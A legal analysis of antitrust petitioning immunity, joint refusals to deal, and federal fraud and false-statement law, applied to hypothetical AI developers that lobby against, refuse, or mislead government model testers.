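The Court narrowed the sham exception in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991). A billboard company in Columbia, South Carolina, controlled more than 95 per cent of the local market. It was on close terms with the city's leaders and sometimes gave their campaigns money and free billboard space. After a competitor arrived, the city passed ordinances restricting new billboards. A jury found that the company and the city had conspired.

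The Supreme Court held that the billboard company was immune. A petition is a sham only if the petitioner uses the process of government, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor. The company wanted the ordinances, so its lobbying was not a sham, even if its methods were improper. The Court also refused to create an exception for conspiracies between companies and officials.

*Professional Real Estate Investors* (1993) turned this into a two-part test, in a dispute over a movie studio's copyright suit against a competitor. A court first asks whether the petition was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable petitioner could realistically expect to succeed. If it was, the court then asks whether the petitioner meant to use the process itself to harm a competitor. The Third Circuit applied the test to a request to an agency in *In re Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation* (2024).

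Suppose a large developer objects to every licence a small rival seeks, on grounds it knows are hopeless, because each objection delays the rival by six months. These objections are shams. If the developer has a reasonable argument and wants the agency to deny the licence, its objection is genuine, even if it hopes the denial will bankrupt the rival.

The sham test is poorly suited to lies, because a liar usually wants the outcome they are petitioning for. A successful lie can even look like a reasonable petition, since the Court said in a footnote that a winning lawsuit is by definition not a sham. In the next footnote, the Court left open whether, and to what extent, a litigant's fraud can lead to antitrust liability.

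### The Merck mumps vaccine case

From 1967 to 2022, Merck was the only company licensed to sell a mumps vaccine in the United States. In the late 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised concerns that doses might contain too little live virus by the end of their 24-month shelf life, and Merck agreed to put more virus in each dose. Doctors sued Merck, and according to the facts on which the Third Circuit decided the case, the extra virus did not solve the problem and Merck did not tell the FDA this. Because there had been no trial, the court had to resolve factual disputes in the doctors' favour. Merck has denied any wrongdoing.

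Merck had a commercial reason to keep quiet. Its rival GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold a comparable vaccine in Europe and wanted to sell it in the United States, where it would have to show that its product was not inferior to Merck's. Weaker claims on Merck's label would make that easier to show. The dissenting judge noted that each month without GSK in the market brought Merck an additional $10 million in revenue.

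Merck then asked the FDA to let it keep its label claims while selling a less potent vaccine. It supported the request with a new trial, Protocol 007, which the doctors called too flawed to measure immune response reliably. The dissent cites evidence that the Merck scientist responsible for the trial's laboratory test had designed it without considering the effect on accuracy. The FDA approved the request. GSK could not reproduce the results on Merck's label and concluded that the FDA would judge GSK's vaccine inferior. GSK later relied on the same or similar tests and won approval in 2022.

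Doctors and medical practices had sued in 2012 under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which did not require them to prove an agreement. They claimed that Merck's deception had kept GSK out for more than a decade and raised the price they paid. A trial judge let the antitrust claim continue in July 2023. On 7 October 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reversed that ruling by two votes to one.

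Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves found "troubling evidence" that Merck had misrepresented facts to extend its monopoly, but held that Merck was immune. Its communications with the FDA were petitioning, whether or not the agency had required them, because Merck was trying to persuade the FDA to leave the label claims unchanged. The petition was not a sham, because Merck wanted the approval and was not using the process merely to delay GSK. GSK's delay resulted from the FDA's decision to approve the label, not from Merck's private conduct.

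The doctors had also argued that staying silent about the potency problem was not petitioning. The majority replied that anyone who petitions an agency has to choose what to include and leave out. If omissions fell outside the protection, plaintiffs could defeat it in almost any case by pointing to something the petitioner had not mentioned.

Judge Patty Shwartz, dissenting, would have let a jury decide. She would have recognised an exception for knowing misrepresentations that changed the result of an adjudicative proceeding. She identified such proceedings by the kind of authority the agency was using, how formally it found facts, how exposed it was to political influence, whether testimony was under oath or penalty of perjury, and whether definite standards and judicial review limited its discretion. In her view, the FDA had acted much like a court because experts had weighed evidence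 about one company and could have imposed sanctions on it. She also thought that Merck's continued use of an inaccurate label could be unlawful private conduct, regardless of what it told the agency.

On 10 February 2025 the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. Three of its judges, Shwartz, Cheryl Krause and Felipe Restrepo, voted for a rehearing. The doctors appealed to the Supreme Court, but the Insurance Journal reported that it declined to take the case in October 2025. Such a refusal sets no national rule and does not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

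### How far the courts really disagree

The doctors told the Supreme Court that ten other federal appeals courts deny blanket protection to intentional misrepresentations, and that the Third Circuit stood alone. According to Chatom Primary Care, the medical practice that led the appeal, some of these courts treat fraud as a kind of sham, while others, including the First and Eleventh Circuits, recognise a separate exception for it. The practice counted the Fourth and Tenth Circuits as undecided.

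The courts do disagree, but less neatly than the count of ten suggests. Shwartz counted eight courts that had recognised or suggested an exception, but one of them, the Fourth Circuit, had expressly left the question open. Chatom Primary Care acknowledged that the Sixth, Eighth and D.C. Circuits had adopted its position in cases decided before *Professional Real Estate Investors*, and that it was unclear how they would treat fraud now. The courts that accept an exception mostly limit it to knowing falsehoods in proceedings that resemble a trial.

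The doctors' prediction that they would have avoided dismissal anywhere else is plausible, but winning at trial would have been harder because they would have had to show that Merck's statements changed the FDA's decision. The agency took no action over the label after it learned of the potency problems and the alleged flaws in Protocol 007, and Merck argued that the statements had made no material difference. A jury might have agreed, or it might have decided that an agency behaves differently once millions of people have received a vaccine.

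The 2024 ruling is not binding precedent, but the majority considered itself bound by two 1999 Third Circuit decisions that rejected a separate fraud exception. A company accused of lying to an agency can therefore still rely on those decisions. Chatom Primary Care pointed out that the Third Circuit includes Delaware, where more than 66 per cent of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated.

### Other laws still apply

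A company that is immune from antitrust law can still be liable under another statute. The federal government took this position in 2010 while defending its case against the tobacco companies, in which the courts had also considered whether petitioning was protected. The government argued that if the right to petition excused every false statement to an agency, it would also defeat the laws against perjury and lying to federal officials. In the Merck case, Judge Shwartz noted that false statements to the FDA can carry criminal penalties.

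The separation is not complete, because the doctrine rests partly on the First Amendment. Some courts apply it to other federal statutes and to state-law claims, according to Chatom Primary Care, and at least one has considered it as a defence in a criminal extortion case. A developer accused of breaking California's SB 53 by misleading the public about catastrophic risk in a lobbying letter could therefore raise a petitioning defence. It would have much more difficulty using that defence for false statements in an incident report that California law required it to file.

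### Whether to overrule or narrow the doctrine

Wu wants the Supreme Court or Congress to overrule *Noerr*. He argues that the legislators who wrote the early antitrust laws worried about monopolists corrupting politics as well as about prices, and that the Court protected petitioning largely to avoid a constitutional question. Later judges extended the immunity to conduct the Constitution does not protect. In 2001 a Louisiana court applied it to allegations that a riverboat company had bribed officials to keep competitors from getting a licence. In 2013 another court applied it to an asphalt company accused of lying to local governments about their regulations.

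Under Wu's proposal, a court would first decide whether the conduct violated antitrust law and then whether the First Amendment protected it. In his example, a coal industry worried about competition from wind power could publish accurate figures on the cost of wind farms and lobby against subsidies for them, even for selfish reasons. Its claim to protection would weaken if it hid behind front groups, and weaken further if it knowingly gave officials false prices. It would have no protection for bribery or sabotage.

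Defenders of *Noerr* can reply that courts should not police the truth of political argument. The railroad case supports this reply. The trial judge identified no specific false statement, yet he awarded substantial damages and an injunction that stopped the railroads from campaigning against trucks at all. If exaggeration could lead to triple damages, a company might stay silent rather than give legislators an estimate that a rival's lawyers could later attack. Political opponents can also answer each other in public, as the truckers did. Wu concedes that the front groups in *Noerr* would raise a difficult First Amendment question even under his approach.

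This reply is much weaker when an agency is deciding one company's case on evidence that the company supplied. In a brief supporting the doctors, the American Antitrust Institute (2025) proposed an exception only for statements in such proceedings that the speaker knew were false and that influenced the decision. The exception would not apply to lobbying. The institute cited a Ninth Circuit observation that adjudicators seldom have the time or resources to investigate for themselves. The FTC similarly held in 2004 that an oil company's deliberate misrepresentations to California's air regulator were not immune.

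The narrower proposal seems preferable, because it deals with the lies that do the most damage to an agency's work and does not ask judges to decide whether campaign literature is true. Its main difficulty is that an agency may use the same test results to decide whether to approve one model and to write a rule for all models, and lawyers would argue over which it was doing when it received the false data.

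Elhauge asks who made the decision that restricted competition. Under his test, a restraint has no immunity if the person or body that imposed it had an objective financial interest in its anticompetitive effects. He makes an exception for non-market activity that cannot be separated from legitimate input to government.

The test explains most of the cases. The governor who vetoed the truck bill had no stake in freight rates, so the railroads were immune from liability for the veto. The railroads did have a stake when their publicity drove away the truckers' customers, but that publicity was inseparable from their lobbying. In *Allied Tube* the steel companies cast the deciding votes themselves, and in *Continental Ore* the company's subsidiary decided who could sell.

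Elhauge's test gives less guidance on false statements. The FDA made the decision in the Merck case and had no financial interest in keeping GSK out, which at first sight favours immunity. But Elhauge accepts that petitioners can be liable for a government's decision in limited circumstances, and he reads *Walker Process* as establishing that these can sometimes include fraud. A court applying his test to false data would still have to decide when the fraud was serious enough to create liability.

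### Four cases involving AI developers

If the three developers sign a letter asking Congress to reject a bill that would require testing before release, *Noerr* protects them, even if they want to save money or to disadvantage a smaller rival that already pays for such tests. It would very probably protect them even if they claimed that testing would cost $400 million a year when their own estimates were $40 million, because the letter is part of political debate. The protection covers their agreement to write the letter. If they also agreed at the same meeting not to admit testers while the bill was pending, they would have to defend that agreement separately.

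If AI developers secretly funded an "Alliance of Independent AI Builders" to tell legislators that testing would ruin start-ups, the facts would closely resemble those in *Noerr*, and the deception would not violate the Sherman Act. The developers might still break a lobbying law that required the alliance to name its backers, and Wu notes that the First Amendment gives no defence to a lobbyist who lies about foreign funding. Their antitrust position would also change if the alliance phoned a rival's customers and urged them to cancel their contracts. The Supreme Court stressed in *Noerr* that the railroads had not been found to have done anything like this.

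**False test data sent jointly to an agency.** Suppose a federal agency licenses AI models for use in hospitals. Three developers jointly tell it that their models refuse 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, although they know the true figure is 97 per cent. The agency makes 99.9 per cent the minimum for a licence, which excludes a fourth developer whose model refuses 98.5 per cent. The fourth developer's position is much like GSK's. In the Third Circuit its antitrust claim would probably fail, because the three developers genuinely wanted the licences and the agency set the minimum. In the First Circuit the claim could probably proceed if the agency was deciding the three developers' own applications, but a general rule-making would be closer to lobbying.

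The result might differ if the data were in a compulsory report that did not ask the agency to do anything. The Third Circuit cited a 2022 California ruling that compulsory answers to an agency are not petitioning when they do not urge the agency to use its discretion. The court readily found, however, that Merck's answers did urge this. If a false report is not a petition, the companies have no immunity for it. A plaintiff would still have to show harm to competition, which would be difficult if the developers had lied only to avoid scrutiny and no rival had suffered. The agency would not need such proof to act under its own statute.

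In a hypothetical case, a small company asks a private association to accept its cheaper testing method in a safety standard for AI models. Three developers that own a competing method pay for 200 employees to join the association and vote the proposal down. Under *Allied Tube*, the developers would have no immunity from antitrust liability for the sales the small company lost because hospitals and insurers would buy only approved tests. Following the association's rules would not protect them, nor would some developers' sincere distrust of the cheaper method.

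A court would then judge the vote by its effect on competition. The developers would be in a better position if independent experts had rejected the method on its merits, under procedures that kept companies with a financial interest from controlling the result. If a government later adopted the standard as law, the developers would be immune from liability for the additional sales the small company lost because of that decision, but still liable for the sales it lost because of the private standard.

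## Court rulings on joint refusals to cooperate

When three AI developers sign a letter against a testing bill, they don't change how they run their businesses. If they also agree to turn government testers away until Congress drops the bill, they are using the refusal to pressure Congress, and *Noerr* gives the refusal much less protection than the letter. The Supreme Court has ruled against lawyers who refused to work for a city and dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers, but it protected a boycott by civil rights campaigners. None of these cases involved a regulator that only wanted to inspect something.

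### Lawyers who stopped taking cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned private lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to represent poor defendants. About 100 of them handled most of these appointments. The city paid them at most $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court, and a bill to raise these limits had failed. In August 1983 the mayor told the lawyers that he sympathised but had no money for a raise.

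The lawyers then agreed to take no new cases after 6 September unless their fees rose, and about 90 per cent of the regulars kept to the agreement. Within ten days, leading figures in the city's justice system thought the system was close to collapse. On 20 September the city council raised the rate to $35, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

The FTC brought a case against the lawyers' association. An administrative judge found the facts proved but wanted to dismiss the complaint, because better pay would improve the defence of poor people and "there was no harm done". The FTC disagreed. It found that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year and ordered the lawyers not to start another.

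The Supreme Court sided with the FTC. It was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that higher pay had improved representation, and that the city would not have acted without the boycott. None of this mattered legally, because the lawyers were competitors who had agreed to cut off supply until the price went up.

The lawyers replied that, like the railroads in *Noerr*, they had only been trying to get a law passed. All nine justices rejected the comparison. The railroads wanted a law that would restrain the truckers, so the government would have imposed any restraint. The Washington lawyers restrained trade themselves by refusing to work. Their refusal would have done the same harm while it lasted even if the council had never voted, and the new law ended it. The lawyers' publicity and lobbying remained lawful, and the FTC's order did not cover them.

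The appeals court wanted the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power, because their boycott also carried a political message. Six justices refused to make this exception. Boycott organisers have to tell the target what they want, so nearly every boycott could qualify for it.

If AI developers jointly stopped selling models to federal agencies until Congress dropped a testing bill, they would be in much the same position as the lawyers. The agencies are paying customers, and the developers would be withholding a product to gain an economic advantage. The precedent applies less clearly to a joint refusal to admit testers, because the city was buying the lawyers' time, whereas CAISI, the federal testing centre, buys nothing from a developer when it tests a model.

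### A boycott that the Constitution protected

The lawyers' other defence relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). In 1966, black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, and the surrounding county gave white officials a list of demands for racial equality. When they received no satisfactory response, they began to boycott white-owned businesses. The merchants sued, and a state judge held 130 defendants liable for about $1.25 million. Mississippi's highest court upheld their liability, finding that they had agreed to use force and threats.

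The US Supreme Court reversed. It held that the merchants could recover losses caused by violence, but not those caused by people peacefully deciding to shop elsewhere. The boycotters were customers who wanted equal treatment and had no financial interest in reducing competition among shops.

The Washington lawyers argued that they too were defending a constitutional right, that of poor defendants to a lawyer. The Supreme Court answered that they had also wanted more money for themselves. It added that protecting every boycott that invoked the Constitution would let government contractors escape antitrust law by inventing their own theories of what the government owed.

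AI developers who refused to cooperate with testers might say they were protecting their users' privacy. A court would ask what else they gained. If the refusal saved each developer three weeks and $10 million per model, the comparison with Port Gibson would fail. The developers would have a better argument if they had agreed only to keep users' private conversations from the testers and had gained no commercial advantage.

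### Dentists who kept back X-rays

In the 1970s, dental insurers tried to control costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. To check a dentist's recommendation, they asked for the patient's X-rays along with the claim form. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) describes how dentists in Indiana organised against this. The state's main dental association persuaded many members to pledge not to send X-rays, but lost enthusiasm for fear of antitrust liability. In 1976, some dentists formed a smaller federation to continue the effort. They called it a union, believing this would protect them, and adopted a "work rule" against sending X-rays with claims.

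The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there could not get the X-rays they wanted. The FTC ordered the federation to stop, an appeals court overturned the order, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored it.

The Court did not apply the per se rule, which it said courts had generally reserved for boycotts in which firms with market power press suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. It used the rule of reason instead but needed little economic analysis. The dentists had agreed to withhold a service that their customers wanted, and they could not point to any benefit for competition. The FTC did not have to define a market or measure market power, because it had shown the agreement's actual effect in two places. It also did not have to prove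 that anyone had paid more for treatment.

The federation argued that insurers might misread X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary care. The Court found no evidence that this had happened. The Court also objected in principle to sellers deciding that their customers could not be trusted with information. It reasoned that even if the X-rays were useless, insurers should be left to discover that themselves and stop requesting them.

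The dentists had also let insurers visit their offices to look at X-rays, but the Court gave this little weight because visits were prohibitively expensive and the insurers had asked for something else. Developers might similarly agree to let testers use their models only in a supervised room at company headquarters. The federation also claimed that Indiana law barred insurers' lay employees from evaluating X-rays. The Court replied that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice just because it may be unlawful. Developers who thought a testing law unconstitutional would therefore be much safer challenging it in court than agreeing with each other to ignore it.

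The FTC had to show that dentists would have cooperated with insurers if they had competed freely. It pointed out that insurers in other states had little trouble getting X-rays, and it produced newsletters in which Indiana dentists worried that competition would lead their colleagues to comply. A case against AI developers would need similar evidence, such as a memo from a sales team urging the company to accept testing before a rival did.

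### The rating agencies' refusal in 2010

Credit rating agencies sell opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law, removed a rule that had shielded the agencies from liability as experts when companies included their ratings in securities filings. Investors would be able to sue over a misleading rating much as they could sue an accountant over certified accounts. Companies needed an agency's written consent to include its rating in a filing, and Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all declined to consent.

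The refusal mattered most for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as car loans. If the sale of such a bond depended on a rating, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the issuer to disclose the rating in its filing. The refusal meant that issuers were not allowed to use the ratings they had to disclose. On 22 July, the day after the act became law, SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit that they would not recommend enforcement action if it left the ratings out. The concession was for six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely, which let the agencies go on rating these bonds without accepting the new liability.

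No court or enforcement agency appears to have found that the three agencies agreed to refuse. Each had an obvious reason to refuse on its own, since consenting would have exposed it to lawsuits. But an agency that consented when its rivals would not could have won their customers, so an agreement is conceivable. Under *Twombly*, that would not be enough to support a lawsuit. If someone had found an agreement, the dentists' case would have been a useful precedent, because the agencies had withheld the form of service that their paying customers needed.

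The SEC backed down even though nobody had shown any coordination. A few firms that supply something essential to a market may defeat a new rule by independently making the same calculation.

### The insulin makers and the clinics

A pending lawsuit raises the question of how much evidence of an agreement a plaintiff needs. Federal law requires drug makers with products covered by Medicare and Medicaid to offer discounts to hospitals and clinics that serve poor patients. Many clinics have no pharmacy, so they have retail pharmacies dispense the discounted drugs they buy. In 2020 Sanofi, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and AstraZeneca restricted discounts on drugs dispensed this way. Two groups of clinics sued, claiming that the four companies had conspired.

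The Second Circuit's *Mosaic Health, Inc. v. Sanofi-Aventis U.S., LLC* (2025) sets out the clinics' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. The companies had lobbied the government to limit the discount programme, using some of the same lobbying firms. On 24 July 2020 President Trump issued an order that did little to help them. AstraZeneca told the health department of its new restrictions the same day, Sanofi announced its own about three days later, and Lilly followed in August and Novo Nordisk in December. The policies had different exceptions, but each company's discounted sales through the affected pharmacies fell by 60 to 90 per cent.

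The trial judge dismissed the case. According to King & Spalding, which represented Novo Nordisk, she thought the clinics were making a "backdoor attempt" to enforce their own reading of the discount law. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived the suit. It held that conduct can be parallel if it is generally similar in substance, timing or effect. The clinics also had to allege "plus factors", circumstances that point towards an agreement.

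The court found that all four companies wanted to escape the discounts. A company acting alone would have risked losing customers to the others, and the government might have excluded its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid. The government could hardly exclude all four, because patients needed the drugs, so by acting together the companies risked only fines. The clinics called this "safety in numbers". The companies also had many chances to talk, through their shared lobbyists and on the board of their trade association, PhRMA.

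In their March 2026 petition to the Supreme Court, the companies said they had acted independently, at different times and with different policies, to stop abuse of the programme. The number of participating retail pharmacies had grown from 1,300 in 2010 to 23,000 in 2019, and pharmacies and clinics were sharing the profit from discounted drugs. Dozens of other manufacturers had also introduced restrictions, and Lilly had adopted a restrictive policy months before the president's order. The companies objected particularly to the use of joint lobbying and trade association membership as evidence of conspiracy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported them, according to Law360's *AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP, et al., Petitioners v. Mosaic Health, Inc., et al* (2026). Koenig (2026) reported that the clinics denied the ruling rested on mere trade group lobbying.

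The companies have a point about lobbying. If courts treated joint petitioning as strong evidence of conspiracy, it would be legally risky even though *Noerr* protects it. The clinics' argument about sanctions is more persuasive because it gives a reason why a company might have refused only if it expected the others to refuse. But if Lilly restricted discounts months before the other three, it was willing to face at least some risk of sanctions alone.

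*Insulin Makers Can't Nix 340B Antitrust Claims On Remand* (Ferrarin, 2026) reported in June that the trial judge, on remand, had let most of the clinics' claims proceed. On 5 October the Supreme Court asked for the views of the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before it (Perlman, 2026). The Court may still decline to hear the case, and no court has found that the four companies conspired.

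The Second Circuit also held that the clinics did not have to prove a breach of the discount law. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that clinics could not sue drug makers under that law, but that ruling did not prevent them from suing over an agreement between competitors. An agreement can violate the Sherman Act even if each company could lawfully have done the same thing alone. AI developers therefore cannot assume that an agreement to refuse voluntary testing is lawful just because each is free to refuse alone.

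### A regulator is not a customer

In these cases, the city paid the lawyers, insurers paid for dental treatment, and the clinics bought insulin. A government tester buys nothing from the AI developers that refuse to cooperate with it, so the main difficulty in an antitrust case against them would be showing who had lost the benefit of competition.

One answer is that the developers' customers want assurance that models are safe. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one that government testers have examined, just as dental patients had reason to prefer dentists who cooperated with their insurers. If developers would otherwise have competed to offer this assurance, an agreement to refuse testing removes a feature that buyers value. The argument depends on buyers learning the results, or at least that a test took place, so it would be weak if the government kept everything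 classified.

Another answer is to look at a different market, where private auditors sell testing services to developers. If developers agree not to hire certain auditors, those auditors lose business directly, whether or not any hospital cares about the results.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil antitrust suits. Of the two, only the Justice Department can prosecute. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private parties can sue for damages. A private plaintiff must show that it suffered the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent, so a tester who was merely shut out of a building would probably have no claim.

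### Four agreements to refuse

Suppose the three developers make 80 per cent of frontier model sales to businesses, and in the same month they all refuse something a US regulator wants. An email recording their agreement would prove that they had acted together. Without such an email, the strength of the evidence depends on what they refused.

If AI developers all refuse voluntary government testing, their similar behaviour is weak evidence of an agreement under *Twombly*. The evidence would be stronger if one developer had been advertising its government tests and stopped on the day the others refused, even though this lost it sales. The affected market would be the sale of frontier models to businesses, and the harm would be the loss of competition over safety assurance. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*.

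The federal agencies would be the most likely plaintiffs. A hospital could sue if it showed that it had paid more or received a worse product, but either would be hard to measure. If it bought the model through a software company, federal law would generally bar it from recovering overcharges because it would be an indirect buyer. A fourth developer that still accepted testing would have a weaker claim, since it could benefit from advertising the only tested model.

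An agreement is easier to infer if a law requires the testing. A regulator might order one developer to withdraw its model but hesitate to remove three models that most businesses rely on, so a developer that would not dare to refuse alone might do so if it knew the others would too. The clinics made the same argument about the insulin makers. The market and the harm to competition would be the same as for voluntary testing, because breaking a testing law does not in itself restrain trade. In practice, the regulator would enforce the testing law first. An antitrust case could add damages for customers and penalties for the agreement itself.

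An agreement to refuse any auditor the regulator accredits would give much stronger grounds for an antitrust claim. Each developer might have its own reasons to distrust a particular auditor, but it is hard to think of an independent reason to reject all of them because they are accredited. The affected market is safety auditing. If the three developers buy most of the audits, an accredited auditor would lose most of its potential customers, and good auditors would stop applying for accreditation. The regulator could end up with no accredited auditors.

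The auditors would also make good plaintiffs. An auditor that could prove it would have won a $4 million contract from each developer might claim its lost profit on $12 million of work, and the law would triple those damages. The developers could argue that outside auditors might leak model weights. That risk could justify reasonable security requirements, but not a refusal to deal with auditors who met them. The per se rule would be more likely to apply if the developers owned an auditing company and were trying to exclude its competitors.

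A voluntary levy is at the other extreme, and an antitrust suit over a joint refusal to pay it would probably fail. Suppose the regulator asks each developer to give $10 million a year to a public testing institute, and all three agree not to pay. Their separate refusals would be almost no evidence of an agreement, since most companies would rather keep the money. Even an email showing the agreement would not help much. The developers are not buying or selling anything when they decline to donate, so it is difficult to name a market that they have restrained. The institute might have to close, but the loss of a donation is not a harm to competition.

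The developers could get into more trouble if they agreed to pay the $10 million and decided together to recover it through the same surcharge on every customer, because they would be fixing part of their price.

### When antitrust law discourages safety work

Some people worry that antitrust law will stop AI developers from doing what governments and the public want. The hardest case is an agreed pause in development. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

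Felstead points out that the features that make a joint pause effective also help to prove an agreement. Developers will not trust each other to stop unless they make commitments, allow verification and accept consequences for cheating. A plaintiff could present the same commitments to a court as the terms of a cartel. Felstead thinks a court might use the rule of reason if an independent auditor applied objective tests, because courts allow some restraints where competitors must cooperate for a product to exist at all. A sports league, for example, needs common rules. But a model can exist without a pause, so the comparison is not strong.

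The dentists' case makes things harder for developers who want to cooperate. The Court would not let sellers defend a restraint by arguing that free competition would lead customers to make dangerous choices. This reasoning would help a plaintiff challenge developers who refused testers on the ground that the public would misunderstand the results, but it would also help a plaintiff challenge a pause that made people safer. Judges might treat catastrophic risks differently because most of the people in danger are not customers, but a company's lawyers could not promise this.

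It is hard to tell how much cooperation the law has prevented, though OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's public models in 2025. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies even if their fears have little legal basis. A promise from federal officials not to sue would remove only part of the risk, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

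The Justice Department and the FTC opened their inquiry into collaboration between competitors on 23 February 2026, after withdrawing their guidelines from 2000. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, former FTC general counsel Abbott (2026) urged the agencies to create safe harbours, which describe conduct they would not ordinarily challenge. These would cover common testing methods, shared categories for reporting incidents and other technical work on AI safety. Congress has already given some protection to joint research ventures and standards bodies. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and the damages they might owe are limited if they notify the government properly.

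Abbott's safe harbours would not cover bare agreements on price or output, or rules that exclude others without a technical or investment-based reason. A pause would probably fall outside them because it limits output. Felstead would prefer Congress to require a pause when models reach specified danger thresholds, but he thinks it is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

Guidance on testing would need to distinguish safety precautions from obstruction. If the three developers agreed that outside testers must use secure computers and pass background checks, they would be protecting their models from theft, and more of them might be willing to admit testers. If they agreed on security requirements that they knew no tester could meet, they would in effect be refusing to admit any. The agencies could protect only the first kind of agreement by asking whether qualified testers can still get access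 to the models and do their work.

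## Cases about deceiving or obstructing a regulator

The three developers on the call might decide that turning testers away would cause too much trouble, and instead let them in but mislead them, for example by handing over a weaker model than the one they plan to sell. Federal criminal law punishes lies to agencies, some kinds of concealment, and the destruction of evidence, whether or not the conduct harms competition.

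### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

The U.S. Code's *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States*, usually called section 371, makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to commit a federal offence or to defraud the United States or one of its agencies. At least one of them must do something to carry out the plan, such as sending an email. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A Justice Department manual treats conspiracy to defraud the government as a separate crime from conspiracy to commit another offence, so a prosecutor who charges it need not identify a second statute that the conspirators meant to break.

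The modern meaning of "defraud" comes from the Supreme Court's *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924). Thirteen people had printed handbills urging men to refuse to register for the draft of 1917, and a trial court convicted them of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing registration. The government relied on *Haas v. Henkel*, a 1910 decision in which the Court had said the statute covered any conspiracy to impair, obstruct or defeat a lawful function of government.

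Chief Justice William Howard Taft replied that *Haas* was about a plot to bribe a government statistician to leak and falsify reports on the cotton crop, for the benefit of speculators. The deceit in that case was undisputed, and the Court had only needed to decide that the crime did not require the government to lose money. Taft then defined the crime as cheating the government out of money or property, or obstructing one of its lawful functions "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". Government lawyers had complained that the handbills contained gross misstatements, but Taft treated the campaign as open defiance of the law rather than fraud. The Court reversed the convictions.

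Prosecutors still have to meet Taft's definition. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, requires an agreement to obstruct a particular agency's lawful functions by deceitful or dishonest means. Developers would therefore not be defrauding the government if they published a joint letter refusing to admit testers. They probably would be if they agreed to give a doctored model to CAISI, the federal testing centre, because evaluating models is part of its lawful work even though the testing is voluntary.

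Critics object that this offence is too broad and that judges largely created it. Taft acknowledged that "defraud" usually means taking something of value by trickery, but courts extended it to obstruction that causes the government no financial loss. In *Curley v. United States* (1904), the First Circuit had already read the statute to cover more than plans to commit other offences. A company can therefore face a felony charge for agreeing to do something that no other criminal statute forbids. In *United States v. Coplan* (2012), an appeal by tax advisers, the Second Circuit expressed scepticism about an offence developed by courts rather than Congress, but considered itself bound by the Supreme Court's decisions.

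Courts have mainly answered the objection by requiring dishonesty, as Taft did. That requirement protects people who oppose a law in public. It gives less guidance to a company that answers an agency's question with something literally true but badly misleading, because neither the statute nor *Hammerschmidt* lists which means count as dishonest.

### False statements and unlawful silence

One person acting alone can commit the offence in section 1001. The statute, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. David H. Safavian* (2008), applies to any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government's three branches. It punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document they know to be materially false, or conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The usual maximum is five years in prison. A statement is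 material if it could influence an official decision, so a lie can be a crime even if the official does not believe it.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that in this statute Congress had given prosecutors extraordinary power to manufacture crimes, as SC Lawyer's *1001 is the Loneliest Number* (2020) recalls. An investigator who already knows the answer to a question can ask it anyway and charge the person if they lie.

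Prosecutors have a harder time when someone has only left out information. David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 he asked the agency's ethics office whether he could accept a free flight to Scotland to play golf with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He did not mention that he had been giving Abramoff information about two government properties. A jury convicted him of concealment, among other offences, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

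The D.C. Circuit reversed all his convictions in June 2008. Both sides accepted that concealment is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. The government argued that federal ethics principles created this duty, and that anyone who starts answering an official's questions must reveal every relevant fact. The court looked for a specific requirement to disclose specific information and found the ethics principles too vague, because people need fair warning of what the criminal law requires. It also noted that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully without volunteering anything. JURIST's *Federal court overturns obstruction conviction of former White House official* (2008) reported that the judges would not make people choose between telling an agency everything and telling it nothing.

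The result was different for the lawyer Gregory Craig, who was also accused of concealing facts in voluntary communications with the government. A U.S. District Court let the charge go to trial because the Foreign Agents Registration Act specified what he had to disclose. The Act requires people who do certain political or publicity work for foreign interests to register. A jury acquitted Craig. *Less Isn't Always More* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2019) advised companies that volunteer information to an agency to check whether another law requires them to include whatever they have left out.

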